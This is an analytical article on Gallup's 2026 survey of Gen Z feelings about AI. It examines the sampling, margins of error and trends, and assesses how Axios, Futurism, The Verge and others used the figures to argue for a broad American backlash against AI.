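# The 2026 Gallup Gen Z survey and the news story of an American backlash against AI

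## What the Gallup survey asked and what it found

In April 2026 the polling company Gallup reported that young Americans had become angrier about artificial intelligence (AI) over the previous year, and less hopeful and excited about it. On May 17 the news site Axios, in *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), cited two polls as evidence of a backlash that crossed generations and parties and had begun to slow the industry. In Gallup's survey, 18% of people aged 14 to 29 said AI made them hopeful, and in a poll by The Economist and YouGov, over 70% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

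The survey behind the 18% is narrower than that use of it suggests. Gallup surveyed 1,572 members of Generation Z (Gen Z) online between February 24 and March 4, 2026. It defines Gen Z as people born from 1997 to 2012. Gallup published the results on April 9 in a report, *The AI Paradox* (2026), and a shorter article, *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026). Most of the questions are about daily use, school, work and the respondent's feelings. The report contains no questions about data centers, regulation or whether AI is moving too fast.

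### Sponsors and sample

Gallup ran the survey with two sponsors, both active in education. The Walton Family Foundation, the charity of the family that founded Walmart, makes grants for schools, rivers and oceans, and its home region in Arkansas. GSV Ventures is a venture capital firm that invests in digital learning and job skills. It manages over $600 million, according to the website of the ASU+GSV Summit, an education technology conference.

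Neither sponsor had an obvious reason to want bad news about AI. *Gen Z Sees AI as Part of Their Future* (2026), the foundation's own summary, published the same day, led with the 78% of students who thought AI should have a place in the classroom and gave no figures for anger or hope. Because the emotion results run against the sponsors' interests, they are somewhat easier to trust. Those interests are easier to see in the choice of topics and in the advice at the end of the report, where Gallup urges employers and educators to offer "structured, purposeful AI engagement."

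The respondents came from the Gallup Panel, a standing group of people who have agreed to take surveys. Gallup says the panel has about 100,000 members, about 80,000 of whom can take surveys online. People cannot sign up themselves, because Gallup recruits members by choosing home addresses and telephone numbers at random. This makes the panel probability-based, meaning that almost everyone in the country has some chance of being invited and Gallup knows roughly what that chance is.

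The other common kind is the opt-in panel, whose members volunteer, often after seeing an advertisement or because they belong to a loyalty program. YouGov, whose poll Axios cited, chooses and weights a sample of these volunteers to resemble the population. Opt-in polls are quick and cheap, but Gallup explains in a note on its methods that nobody knows how likely any given person was to end up in the panel, so the usual margin-of-error calculation does not strictly apply.

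The difference matters most for young people. In *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels*, Stephen Raynes of Gallup ran 20 checks for careless or automated answers on 2,220 members of the Gallup Panel and 7,069 people who had taken a nearly identical survey through opt-in vendors. Adults aged 18 to 29 failed an average of 1.1 checks in the Gallup Panel and 3.5 in the opt-in samples. Gallup has a commercial interest in this result, but the Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* also identifies young people as a group for which opt-in polls are error-prone. Random recruitment has limits too, since many people ignore the invitation.

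Gallup's panel members are adults, so it reached the 695 respondents aged 14 to 18 through parents on the panel who had said that a child of 18 or younger lived with them. The other 877, aged 18 to 29, were panel members themselves. More than four in ten respondents were therefore recruited through a parent. Teenagers who live with neither parent had little chance of inclusion, and a parent who dislikes surveys or AI could have kept a child out. Gallup does not indicate how often that happened. It also surveyed the parents and found that students whose parents often use AI use it more themselves.

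### Five feelings about AI

The figures in the headlines come from one set of statements. Each statement began "Artificial intelligence makes me ..." and ended with a different feeling. Respondents could strongly agree, agree, neither agree nor disagree, disagree, or strongly disagree with each one. The published percentages combine "strongly agree" and "agree." Gallup had asked about four of the feelings a year earlier, in the survey for *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence*, and added curiosity in 2026.

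| "Artificial intelligence makes me ..." | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 36% | 22% | −14 |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | −9 |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | +9 |
| Anxious | 41% | 42% | +1 |
| Curious | not asked | 49% | – |

Excitement fell from 36% to 22%. The difference between the two percentages is 14 percentage points, and the drop relative to the original 36% is 39 percent. Both descriptions are correct, but a 39 percent drop sounds much worse.

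While 18% of respondents said they feel hopeful, some of the other 82% chose the middle answer rather than disagreeing. Respondents could also agree with several of the statements or with none. Gallup broke down the overlaps in 2025: 26% of Gen Z reported only excitement or hope, 30% only anxiety or anger, 17% at least one feeling of each kind, and 27% none of the four. The most common answer in 2026 was curiosity, which people can feel alongside either anger or excitement.

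The wording also doesn't specify what people are angry at. A student who resents classmates for cheating with a chatbot, a designer who has lost work to one, and someone who objects to AI companies all give the same answer. The scale doesn't measure how much the feeling matters to people compared with their other concerns, either.

### The change since 2025, and how much of it could be chance

Every trend described here is a comparison of two surveys. Gallup conducted the first from March 6 to 13, 2025, with 3,465 respondents aged 13 to 28. They came from the same panel as the 2026 respondents, and Gallup also reached the teenagers through their parents. The 2026 sample is less than half as large. Gallup gives a margin of error of ±2.4 percentage points for 2025 and ±3.6 for 2026.

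A margin of error describes how far a poll result is likely to differ from the true figure solely because the pollster questioned a sample rather than everyone. Pollsters usually state it at 95% confidence. According to the Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, this means that if a pollster ran a survey with a 3-point margin 100 times, about 95 of the results should be within 3 points of the figure for the whole population.

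For a simple random sample, in which each person has the same chance of selection, the margin depends on the number of respondents *n* and the share *p* who give a certain answer:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

It is widest when *p* is one half, and pollsters quote that widest value for the survey as a whole. With 1,572 respondents it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25/1,572), or about 2.5 points. Gallup states 3.6. The gap comes mostly from weighting. Some groups answer surveys less readily than others, so the pollster counts each of their answers for more, and a sample in which some people count double is at the mercy of those people's quirks. (For a later survey in the series, Gallup (2026) weighted by gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region.)

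Statisticians call the loss of precision the design effect. Langer Research, a polling firm, gives the example of 1,000 respondents with a design effect of 1.5, who provide only as much information as a simple random sample of 667. The effective size of the 2026 survey can be calculated from Gallup's published margin of error, 3.6 points. A simple random sample with that margin would have 0.25 × (1.96/0.036)² members, or about 740, a little under half the survey's actual number of respondents. The 2025 survey shrinks in the same proportion, from 3,465 to about 1,670.

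A change between two surveys carries the errors of both. The rule in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparing American Community Survey (ACS) Estimates Using Margins of Error* is to square the two margins, add them and take the square root:

√(3.6² + 2.4²) = √18.72 ≈ 4.3 points

Chance in the sampling would not usually produce a change larger than 4.3 points. Excitement fell by 14 points, more than three times that margin, while hope fell and anger rose by 9 points each, about twice the margin. Excitement probably fell by between 10 and 18 points, and anger probably rose by between 5 and 13. The 4.3-point margin is slightly too large for answers well away from 50%. For hope, which fell from 27% to 18%, the margin is closer to 3.5 points. Anxiety rose by one point, which is within the margin.

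So sampling error is unlikely to explain the three big shifts. The margin of error does not cover other explanations, which have to be considered separately.

One possible explanation is age, since Gallup surveyed the same birth years in 2026, when they were a year older. Gallup's *Gen Z Is Using AI* (2025), the press release for the first survey, gives anxiety at 53% among Gen Z adults and 21% among those still at school. Gen Z spans 16 birth years, so about a sixteenth of its members leave school each year. If those school leavers became as anxious as the adults, overall anxiety would rise by a sixteenth of the 32-point gap, or two points. Even if all of them lost their excitement about AI, that would account for about six points of the 14-point fall in excitement. The change in the mix of students and adults is therefore too small to explain the results. But two surveys of one generation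 cannot settle whether the remaining members became more negative about AI because of events or because they were a year older.

Another possible explanation is that the 2026 questionnaire added "curious," a milder word than "excited." Some respondents who were merely interested in AI may have agreed in 2025 that it made them excited, then a year later agreed only that it made them curious. The effect, if it exists, may be slight, because respondents rated each feeling separately and did not have to choose between the two. It would not explain why more people agreed that AI made them angry.

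Most of the remaining errors that Pew lists, such as people declining to take part or answering less than candidly, would distort a single year's figure more than the difference between years. Gallup used the same panel, the same statements and almost the same weeks of the year, so a steady bias would largely cancel out. Pew advises waiting to see whether later polls repeat any striking shift. Gallup surveyed Gen Z again between May 22 and June 9, 2026, with 3,199 respondents, but its August release from that survey is about engagement at school and has no new figures on feelings about AI, so the trend in this series still has only two data points.

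### Use

Gallup asked people how often they use AI in daily life. In 2026, 22% said daily and 29% weekly, so 51% used it at least once a week. Another 11% used it monthly, 20% used it once every few months, and 19% never used it. K-12 students (up to the end of high school) were more likely than adults to use it at least weekly, at 56% against 48%. Gallup intended the survey to be about generative AI, which produces text or images on request, but this question referred only to "artificial intelligence," so some respondents may have been thinking of other kinds of AI.

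The comparable figure for weekly use in 2025 was 47%. The four-point rise falls just short of the 4.3 points needed for statistical significance, so Gallup described use as steady. That is fair if "steady" means that the survey did not detect a change, but the true change could be anywhere from nothing to a rise of about eight points. The smaller sample accounts for part of this uncertainty. If Gallup had matched the 2025 margin of error of 2.4 points, the threshold would have been 3.4 points and the same rise would have been significant. The data rule out a large fall in use, but they are weaker evidence for Gallup's description of "plateauing use," which implies that use has stopped growing.

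Feelings and use go closely together, with daily users far more positive than people who never touch the technology.

### Learning, thinking and speed

Gen Z still tended to credit AI with saving time, though less than before. In 2026, 56% agreed that AI tools can help them work faster, down from 66%, and 46% agreed that the tools can help them learn faster, down from 53%. Both drops exceed the margin of error for a change between surveys. They seem odd at first, because both questions were about what the tools can do, and the tools improved that year. People may have been judging by their own results, or their general mood may have affected their answers to a practical question, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

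Gallup also asked whether AI would help or hurt three mental skills. The results here combine answers of "a little" and "a lot", and the remaining respondents expected neither help nor harm.

| Skill | Help, 2025 | Help, 2026 | Hurt, 2025 | Hurt, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for accurate information | 43% | 37% | 38% | 39% |
| Coming up with new ideas | 42% | 31% | 36% | 38% |
| Thinking carefully about information | 22% | 25% | 49% | 42% |

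For the first two skills, the share of people expecting AI to help fell, while the share expecting harm barely changed. Many people seem to have gone from expecting help to expecting little effect, which is disappointment more than alarm. For the third skill, careful thinking, the share expecting harm fell by seven points, as much as the share who believed AI speeds up learning. Gallup reported the learning result as a decline but wrote that concern about critical thinking was not significantly different from 2025. It may have tested the answers in another way, since the share expecting help with careful thinking rose by only three points. By the Census Bureau's rule, though, the evidence for both seven-point declines is equally solid, and the drop in expected harm is the only clear shift in AI's favor among these questions.

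Gallup reported that eight in ten Gen Zers thought it very likely (34%) or somewhat likely (46%) that using AI tools would make it harder for them to learn in future. But Gallup asked only about AI "designed to mainly complete tasks faster." That wording suggests a tool that does the homework, and a person could easily expect such a tool to hinder learning while expecting a patient AI tutor to help. The education news site K-12 Dive reported that students were somewhat less worried than adults, at 74% against 83%. Gallup gave no 2025 figure for this question, so the result can't show whether opinion has changed.

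### School and work

Practical acceptance of AI grew among students in the same year that anger about it rose. The share who expected to know how to use AI in daily life by the time they left high school rose from 44% to 56%. The share who said their school had rules on AI rose from 51% to 74%. Where rules existed, 65% of students could use AI for schoolwork, up from 55%. Only 28% said their school supplied AI tools.

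These results come from 656 students, with a margin of error of 5.4 points, compared with 1,460 students and 3.3 points in 2025. The margin of error for a change between the two years is therefore 6.3 points. The 12-point rise in expected skill is larger than that. Gallup's key findings also list an increase from 47% to 52% in students who thought they would need AI for college or other classes after high school, but that change is within the margin of error.

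Young workers were the most pessimistic group. In 2026, 48% of employed Gen Zers said the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, 15% said the benefits outweighed the risks, and 37% said they were about equal. A year earlier, 37% had seen greater risks and 20% greater benefits. (The 2025 report gives the first figure as 36%, a difference too small to matter.) Gallup does not publish a margin of error for workers alone. For everyone who had left school, it is 4.6 points in 2026 and 3.3 in 2025, so the margin for a change between the two years is 5.7 points, and the margin for workers must be somewhat larger. The 11-point rise in the share who saw greater risks is still well outside that margin, but the five-point drop in the share who saw greater benefits is too small to be evidence of a change.

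The workers also have doubts about work done with AI. When asked which they would trust more, 69% chose work done by a person without AI, 28% chose work done with AI's help, and 3% chose work done by AI alone. These answers were similar to the previous year's, so workers became more pessimistic about AI's risks without a matching loss of trust in what it produces. This suggests that they are worried about jobs. Zach Hrynowski, a senior education researcher at Gallup, made the same connection in Axios's *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026). He said that shrinking prospects for entry-level workers may be driving the anger, and that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest. His explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from who is angry, because Gallup's report includes no question about people's reasons.

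## The view that young people are using AI but liking it less

Gallup drew a milder conclusion from these results than Axios did in May. Its report ends by describing a generation "neither wholly rejecting AI nor fully embracing it." Most of the April coverage, though not Futurism's or Breitbart's, similarly said that young people were still using AI but liked it less.

The share of Gen Z who never use AI hardly changed, from 21% in 2025 to 19% in 2026, which suggests that young people aren't giving it up. Most of their use doesn't look forced either. In 2025, Gallup found that 59% of Gen Z adults used AI at least once a month, but only 30% did so for work. College assignments must account for some of the difference, but much of it is probably voluntary use.

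The other half of the case is that enthusiasm fell even among young people who use AI daily. Between the two surveys, the share of them who felt excited about AI fell by 18 percentage points to 44%, and the share who felt hopeful fell by 11 points to 38%. Daily users already had reservations in 2025, when Gallup asked adults to choose between a human and an AI version of five services at the same price, including a doctor and a financial adviser. No more than 30% of daily users preferred the AI for any of them.

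### How the April coverage told it

Gallup and its sponsors published the same numbers on April 9 under headlines with quite different tones. Gallup's was "Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs." The sponsors' press release, the Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026), opened with young people's anger. "Resentment" was the foundation's word; Gallup had asked about anger, not resentment. The foundation also wrote that growth in use "has slowed to a crawl," but Gallup had measured weekly use only twice, and it takes at least three measurements to show a slowdown.

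The release contrasts oddly with the upbeat summary the foundation published the same day. The bad news was less awkward for the foundation than it might seem, because a charity that funds education can use either message. Romy Drucker, who directs the foundation's education program, called the findings "a call to act."

Even in this release, Stephanie Marken, a senior partner at Gallup, gave the milder reading, saying that Gen Z "isn't rejecting AI outright" but is reassessing AI's role. Hart (2026), in *Gen Z's love-hate relationship with AI*, a news story for The Verge, quoted her and described young people as disillusioned with AI, "just not enough to stop using it." Hart also repeated the line about growth slowing to a crawl and attributed it to Gallup.

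When Axios asked why AI use had not fallen as young people's feelings about it worsened, Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski attributed this to "reticent acceptance" that AI is here to stay. He told Walsh (2026), in the Education Week article *Frustration, Skepticism*, that a student can be nervous or angry about AI and still recognize that school and work will require it. He also called anger and anxiety the most prevalent emotions, but curiosity was more common than either, and his claim is true only of the four feelings measured in both surveys.

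The New York Times story of April 9, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *Gen Z is using AI, but doesn't feel great about it*, ended by suggesting that young people's attitudes might still change, because curiosity was the feeling they reported most. That is a reasonable hope, but there is no 2025 figure for curiosity, so nobody can tell whether it has risen or fallen. Curiosity also isn't the same as approval, since 28% of those who never use AI said they were curious about it.

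The Times interviews show the mixture better than the percentages do. Abigail Hackett, a 27-year-old tourism worker in Alaska who had taken the survey, found that some AI tools saved her time at work, but she hesitated to let them draft her messages to other people because she considered that a human task and did not want her social skills to weaken. Sydney Gill, a 19-year-old student at Rice University, had been optimistic in high school about AI as a way to learn. Now that she had to choose a major, she feared AI might replace any work that interested her. Ryan Guckian, a software tester in Detroit and another survey respondent, used ChatGPT every day and said that most of what he had seen hadn't scared him.

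### Feelings by frequency of use

Gallup published the feelings of daily users and of people who never use AI. We can combine those figures with the overall results to estimate the feelings of everyone in between. Daily users are 22% of Gen Z and 18% of them are angry, so they contribute 0.22 × 18, or 4.0 points, to the 31% of Gen Z who are angry. Those who never use AI are 19% of Gen Z and 59% of them are angry, so they contribute 0.19 × 59, or 11.2 points. The other 15.8 points must come from the remaining 60% of Gen Z, which means about 26% of that group are angry. The middle column below gives the same estimate for each feeling.

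| "Artificial intelligence makes me ..." | Daily users | In between (estimated) | Never use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 69% | 48% | 28% |
| Excited | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 38% | 15% | 2% |
| Anxious | 28% | 41% | 60% |
| Angry | 18% | 26% | 59% |

People who never use AI are less than a fifth of Gen Z but a little over a third of those who feel angry about it, accounting for 11.2 of the 31 percentage points. Daily users are a slightly larger group but make up about an eighth of those who feel angry.

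Gallup's description, "neither wholly rejecting AI nor fully embracing it", fits the middle group well. About a quarter of them are angry, a fifth are excited and nearly half are curious. But people who never use AI come close to rejecting it, since 59% of them are angry and 2% are hopeful. The description is therefore partly an average of people who feel very differently about AI.

Hrynowski disagreed with that interpretation in *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence*, a story in The 74, an education news site that the Walton Family Foundation helps to fund. He said the survey did not show one group adopting AI and loving it while another avoided it and felt negative. He is right that few people love it, and people who use AI at least occasionally still make up nearly two-thirds of those who are angry. But he plays down the wide gap between the first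 and last columns.

Some journalists got the relationship backward. In *Gen Z turning its back on AI isn't irrational*, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote for Fortune that young people feel worse about AI the more they engage with it, citing bigger drops in sentiment among daily users than among people who never use it. Excitement did fall by more percentage points among daily users (18) than among non-users (about six). But only 10% of non-users were excited in 2025, so the share of non-users who were excited fell by more than half, while the share of daily users fell by less than a third. After the drop, daily users were still 11 times as likely as non-users to be excited.

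At the end of April, The Verge made the same claim in the headline of a feature, *The more young people use AI, the more they hate it*. The interviews in it fit Gallup's pattern better than the headline does. Meg Aubuchon, an art teacher in Los Angeles, said she avoided chatbots and would accept lower pay for a career without them. Sharon Freystaetter left a job in cloud computing over ethical concerns and now switches off AI features where she can. Emma Gottlieb often uses AI to search technical documents for her job. She was scathing about the industry, but her view of the tools was much milder than hatred. She compared them to fast food, which is easy and cheap.

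### Whether use improves feelings

One possible explanation for the pattern in the table is that using AI makes people like it more. Someone who tries a chatbot may find it useful, or at least less alarming than they expected. Gallup leans toward this explanation when it describes a relationship between "familiarity with AI and more favorable perceptions" and advises schools and employers to organize better ways of using AI. Hrynowski went further in the interview with Walsh, saying that students become a little less anxious and angry when a teacher shows them a good way to use it.

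But feelings may also affect how much people use AI. If students who already dislike AI avoid it and enthusiasts use it daily, the same table would appear even if using AI had no effect on anyone's feelings. Gallup acknowledged a version of this problem in 2025, when it found that heavier users saw more benefits in AI. It wrote that they might use AI more because they expected benefits, or might notice the benefits because they used it more.

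A third possibility is that something else, such as a person's age, job or circle of friends, affects both how often they use AI and how they feel about it, without either causing the other. Students still at school use AI more than adults do and were much less anxious about it in 2025. Young men used it slightly more than young women, and were more likely to be excited than anxious.

One survey cannot separate these explanations because it records each person's use and feelings only once, and a second survey of different people does not help much. Gallup would need to question the same people repeatedly to see whether their use or their feelings changed first. An experiment that gave randomly chosen people a reason to use AI more would be even better. The comparison with 2025 does show that any good effect of use was too weak to keep daily users as enthusiastic as they had been.

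### What changed among frequent users

The 18-point fall in daily users' excitement is too large to blame on chance. Gallup publishes no margin of error for this group, but if weighting reduces its precision as much as it does the full sample's, the margin for a change since 2025 is about nine points for percentages near 50%. The fall in excitement is twice that, while the 11-point fall in hope is only just outside the margin.

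Some of the fall could have come from new daily users who were less excited to begin with, because daily users grew from 19% to 22% of Gen Z. But if the original 19% had stayed as excited as before, at 62%, and none of the newcomers were excited, excitement in the group would have fallen only to about 54%. That is a drop of eight points, while the actual drop was 18. So unless many other people also moved in and out of the group, some daily users must have become less excited.

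Gallup reports in the detailed findings that daily users' anger and anxiety were "statistically similar" to the year before, but writes in the closing section that "negative sentiment is rising even among frequent users." These statements conflict if "frequent users" means daily users. Both could be true if the term includes weekly users, but the report gives no trend for that group. Gallup's shorter article repeats the finding about daily users and omits the claim about frequent ones. Hrynowski told The 74 that the "super user group" was less excited, less hopeful and also "more angry," but the published results do not support the claim about anger.

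They do not rule it out either. For a percentage as low as 18%, the margin of error on a change among daily users is about seven points, so anger in the group could have risen from 11% to 18% without Gallup detecting it. Even then, daily users would account for only about two points of the nine-point rise in anger across Gen Z. The rest would have come from people who use AI less often or never. If daily users' anger did not change, anger among everyone else rose from about 23% to about 35%.

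Excitement, by contrast, fell by about as many percentage points among people between the two extremes as it did among daily users. The same kind of estimate puts excitement in that middle group at about 37% in 2025 and 19% in 2026. The view that young people are using AI but liking it less therefore describes the loss of enthusiasm well. It explains less about the new anger, most of which arose among people who do not use AI every day.

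There is also some reason to doubt that use held steady. The Verge suggests that AI has become embarrassing and that many young people won't admit to using it. If more people hid their use in 2026 than in 2025, real use could have grown while the survey figure stayed almost level. Gallup avoided this problem in one question by asking students about their classmates. The share who thought that most or all of their classmates used AI for schoolwork when it wasn't allowed rose from 32% to 41%, which is more than the 6.3-point margin of error for a change among students. Forbidden use may have grown, or students may only have become more suspicious of each other.

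### Explanations for the anger

Gallup did not ask people why AI made them angry, so all the explanations in the April coverage are interpretations. This includes Hrynowski's own explanations, one of which he described to The 74 as a working theory.

That theory is a version of the entry-level jobs explanation Hrynowski gave Axios. He imagines a student who has spent four years and a lot of money on college, only to find AI disrupting their chosen industry. The greater anger he reported among the oldest members of Gen Z would fit this explanation, as would young workers' growing pessimism about AI. Graduates did face a poor job market. Lichtenberg gives an unemployment rate of 5.7% for recent college graduates in the last quarter of 2025, above the national rate. He also cites a Harvard working paper which found that junior hiring fell by nearly 8% within six quarters at companies that adopted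 AI. Some economists attribute part of the weakness to excessive hiring in 2021. But what young people believe caused the poor market matters more for explaining their anger than the actual cause.

Other evidence suggests that many of them do connect the two. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center in August, reported that young adults were increasingly concerned about AI and feared it would take jobs. In Axios' *America's job market optimism gap is the worst in the world* (2026), Gallup's Benedict Vigers said that optimism about the job market had fallen most among educated young Americans not yet working full time, and he inferred that AI was likely part of the reason.

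The jobs theory doesn't easily explain why anxiety barely changed, since fear of losing a career before it starts should make people anxious. Perhaps people who were already anxious began to blame AI and became angry as well. Gallup could check this by publishing how the feelings overlapped in 2026, as it did for 2025. It could also compare graduates with people the same age who did not go to college, since graduates should be angrier if Hrynowski's theory is right.

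Gallup suggests that worries about learning and creativity may lie behind the growing skepticism. Such worries are common, and in a separate Harvard-Gallup study cited by The Verge, 79% of young adults were concerned that AI makes people lazier. But they do not explain well why anger rose when it did, because fear that AI would hurt careful thinking eased over the year and fear that it would hurt creativity hardly changed. People can also hold these worries without disliking AI. In 2025, 43% of daily users thought it would hurt their careful thinking and 33% thought it would help, yet most daily users were excited about it. The loss of excitement is easier to connect with creativity, because fewer people than in 2025 expected AI to help them come up with ideas.

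Fortune published two opposing explanations. Lichtenberg blamed colleges for keeping AI from students who would need it, citing a Gallup finding that 42% of college students said their school discouraged its use and 11% said their school banned it. In May, Fortune (2026) argued that adults had embraced AI first and then required young people to use it, whereas young people had discovered video games and social media for themselves. As evidence, it cited the rise in schools with rules on AI. But such rules may ban AI rather than require it, and only a minority of students said their school supplied AI tools.

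Hrynowski also suggested in The 74 that young people learned from social media to distrust new technology. Many respondents were growing up when Vivek Murthy, then surgeon general, called for warning labels on social media. Gizmodo's *Gen Z's Use of AI Is Plateauing as Youth Feel Less Hopeful* adds reports of chatbots harming vulnerable teenagers, and AI's effects on war and the environment. Any of these could have made some people angry. Concern about jobs is the best-supported explanation, mainly because young workers' view of AI worsened over the same year, but the survey cannot show how much of the anger it accounts for.

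## The view that a broad backlash has begun and could slow the industry

Some writers drew a much bigger conclusion from the same survey. *Usually, Young People Embrace New Technology*, published in mid-April by the technology news site Futurism, argued that Gen Z's attitude to AI was "a major headwind for the tech industry." Its reasoning was that young people had helped make the Walkman, the iPhone and Napster successful, and that when they rejected a product, such as Microsoft's Zune music player or the social network Google+, it was often a very bad sign. The comparison is imperfect because few people bought a Zune, whereas about half of Gen Z use AI every week, a figure Futurism left out.

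Futurism also wrote that excitement had dropped "14 percent" and hopefulness "nine percent," when Gallup had reported percentage points. A 14 percent fall from 36% would have left excitement at 31%, not 22%, so the mistake made the change look smaller than it was. But where Gallup had used the word "angry," Futurism wrote "outright anger," a phrase from the Walton Family Foundation's press release.

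The article then linked the survey to an attack in April, when a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The man had reportedly written about the risk AI could pose to humanity, and Futurism thought this matched the survey's findings. But Gallup had not asked about that risk. Its closest question went to the 59% of school students who had talked to their parents about AI, and 83% of them said they had discussed how it may affect the world in the future. Gallup had also finished the survey about five weeks before the attack.

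By May 1, Futurism was describing a "growing rebellion." Tangermann (2026), in *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way*, repeated the "nine percent" figure and cited a report co-published by the AI company Writer, in which 44% of Gen Z workers said they were sabotaging their employer's AI strategy in at least one way. The report's broad definition of sabotage included refusing to use AI tools, but also typing confidential company information into chatbots, which is careless use of AI rather than a rejection of it.

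### The argument Axios made

A May 17 Axios article combined the survey with several other kinds of evidence. It opened by saying that if AI were running for office, "it would be losing in a landslide." Graduates in Florida had just booed a speaker who praised AI, and Axios said she could have avoided this by checking the polls, beginning with Gallup's 18%.

Axios wrote that the "disdain" spanned generations and parties. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast. In other YouGov polling, negative views of AI had risen from 34% to just over 50% in three years. Axios also covered data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI companies depend on. Developers had canceled a record number in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance, according to the data service Heatmap Pro. Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that public pushback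 was emerging as a "binding constraint," and the investment bank Jefferies told clients that the setbacks were hurting investors' confidence.

The backlash argument is that Americans of all ages and both parties are turning against AI strongly enough to slow the industry. It is stronger than it may look, because it does not require anyone to stop using AI. AI companies need data centers to answer their customers' requests and build better models. A few hundred residents can sometimes stop a data center by putting pressure on a county board, even if half of them use ChatGPT. If enough communities do this, computing power becomes scarce and expensive, and investors who were paying for rapid growth may hold back. Politicians of both parties have a reason to side with the residents, since the opposition includes voters from both parties. Steady use of AI therefore does not refute the argument,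 and growing use would make the problem worse by increasing the need for data centers.

The Gallup survey therefore matters less to the argument than its place near the top of the article suggests. Gallup did not ask Gen Z about data centers, and older people make most decisions about them. If Axios had left out the 18%, its case that opposition could slow the industry would have been almost as strong. The survey does add some evidence that dislike of AI may last, because the people it covers will vote and work for decades.

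Axios included some caveats, writing that negative feeling "could" become a financial liability if it continued to limit access to computing power, and that AI was bound to be a central part of American life in some form. It also noted that opinion worldwide was improving. In data from Stanford, the share of people expecting AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. But the article also said that the backlash was "already showing signs of slowing the industry," and its headline said that a "hate wave is here."

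### Hope, speed and the three-year trend

People who don't say AI makes them hopeful are not necessarily hostile to it. Only a minority of Gen Z felt hopeful in 2025 too, when more of them were excited about AI than angry. Hope is not common among older people either. At the start of April, YouGov (2026) asked adults to choose any number of feelings about advances in AI from a list, and 23% chose "hopeful" while 54% chose "cautious."

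The same Gallup survey contained better evidence for a wave of hatred. The share of Gen Z who said AI made them angry had risen by nine points in a year, as Axios itself reported in April. That change is in the direction the headline describes, but more than two-thirds still did not say AI made them angry.

The survey's timing is another weakness. Gallup's fieldwork ended on March 4, more than ten weeks before the article. The attack on Altman's home, Meta's announcement that it would cut 10% of its staff, and the graduation speeches all came in between. Young people may well have been angrier by mid-May than they were in the winter, but the survey can't show that. The Economist/YouGov poll, which came out in the week of the article, was much better suited to the purpose.

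Axios's May article also left out young people's curiosity about AI. It mentioned neither their steady use of it nor the warmer feelings of daily users, both of which Axios had reported in April. These omissions barely affect the argument about data centers, but they make "hate" easier to believe. On May 19, two days after the "hate wave" article, Axios's *The new college graduation ritual* (2026) ended with the opposite emphasis: "Young people aren't vehemently anti-AI." It reported that they were using AI for homework, brainstorming and entertainment, and were afraid of being left behind.

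The evidence on parties is sounder. Large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, with a gap of only nine points between them. But agreement about speed doesn't establish the "disdain" that Axios described, since someone who uses AI happily every day may still want the companies to slow down.

The May 17 article supported its claim that the feeling spans generations with only the Gallup figure, which covers one generation, and the YouGov figure, which combines them all. The May 19 article cited more useful numbers from a poll by Axios and Harris. About 42% of Gen Z expected AI to hurt the pay and job prospects of people like themselves, compared with 33% of millennials, 39% of Generation X and 37% of baby boomers. Worry about jobs does seem fairly even across generations, although only a minority of each expected this harm.

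The rise from 34% to just over 50% in three years is the least secure figure in the article. Axios did not name the survey question behind it. YouGov has repeatedly asked whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative, and 34% answered "negative" in December 2024, only 17 months before the article. That share reached 47% in June 2025 and was 46% in early April 2026. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) does report a figure just over 50% from the May poll, but it was the 51% who felt pessimistic about AI's effects on society, which is a different question.

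If Axios used these numbers, it gave the wrong starting date and compared answers to two different questions. The rise would still be real, but most of it would have happened before the middle of 2025, well before the events the article describes. Axios may have had other YouGov data. It left the trend out of the shorter version of the article (Axios, 2026) that it sent to newsletter subscribers on May 18, perhaps only to save space.

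A later poll is another reason to be careful about the three-year claim. In July, Gallup and Bentley University reported that 39% of adults thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 31% in 2025 and 40% in 2023. The rise since 2025 looks like a backlash, but on this measure opinion had returned to about where it was in 2023.

### The commencement speeches

The most vivid scenes in the backlash story were of graduates booing. The first to attract wide attention came in May at the University of Central Florida, where arts and humanities graduates booed when Gloria Caulfield, a real estate executive, called the rise of AI "the next industrial revolution." Surprised, she asked the people behind her what had happened. The graduates cheered when she said that AI had not been a factor in their lives only a few years earlier.

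On May 15, a crowd of about 10,000 graduates at the University of Arizona repeatedly jeered Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. He told them he understood their fear that "the jobs are evaporating," but also compared AI to a rocket ship and said they should accept any seat on it. Scott Borchetta, a music executive, told graduates of Middle Tennessee State University that AI was rewriting music production, and answered their boos with "Deal with it." At Glendale Community College in Arizona, an AI system skipped several students' names, and the crowd booed the college's president when she blamed the technology.

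Hollingsworth and Gecker (2026), in *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026*, interviewed some of the graduates for the Associated Press. Olivia Malone, who heard Schmidt in Arizona, said that students were "discouraged from using it and penalized for using it," and then had to listen to a champion of AI. Sami Wargo joined in the booing at Marquette University in Milwaukee, which had kept an Adobe AI expert as its speaker despite a student petition. She had applied for about 30 jobs without success. Many of the employers advertised for people who could "collaborate with AI," but she didn't know what the phrase meant, and most of her classes had not allowed students to use AI.

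Both women resented a change in the rules that put them at a disadvantage. That complaint is more specific than hatred of the technology, and it fits the explanation that Gen Z's anger is about jobs.

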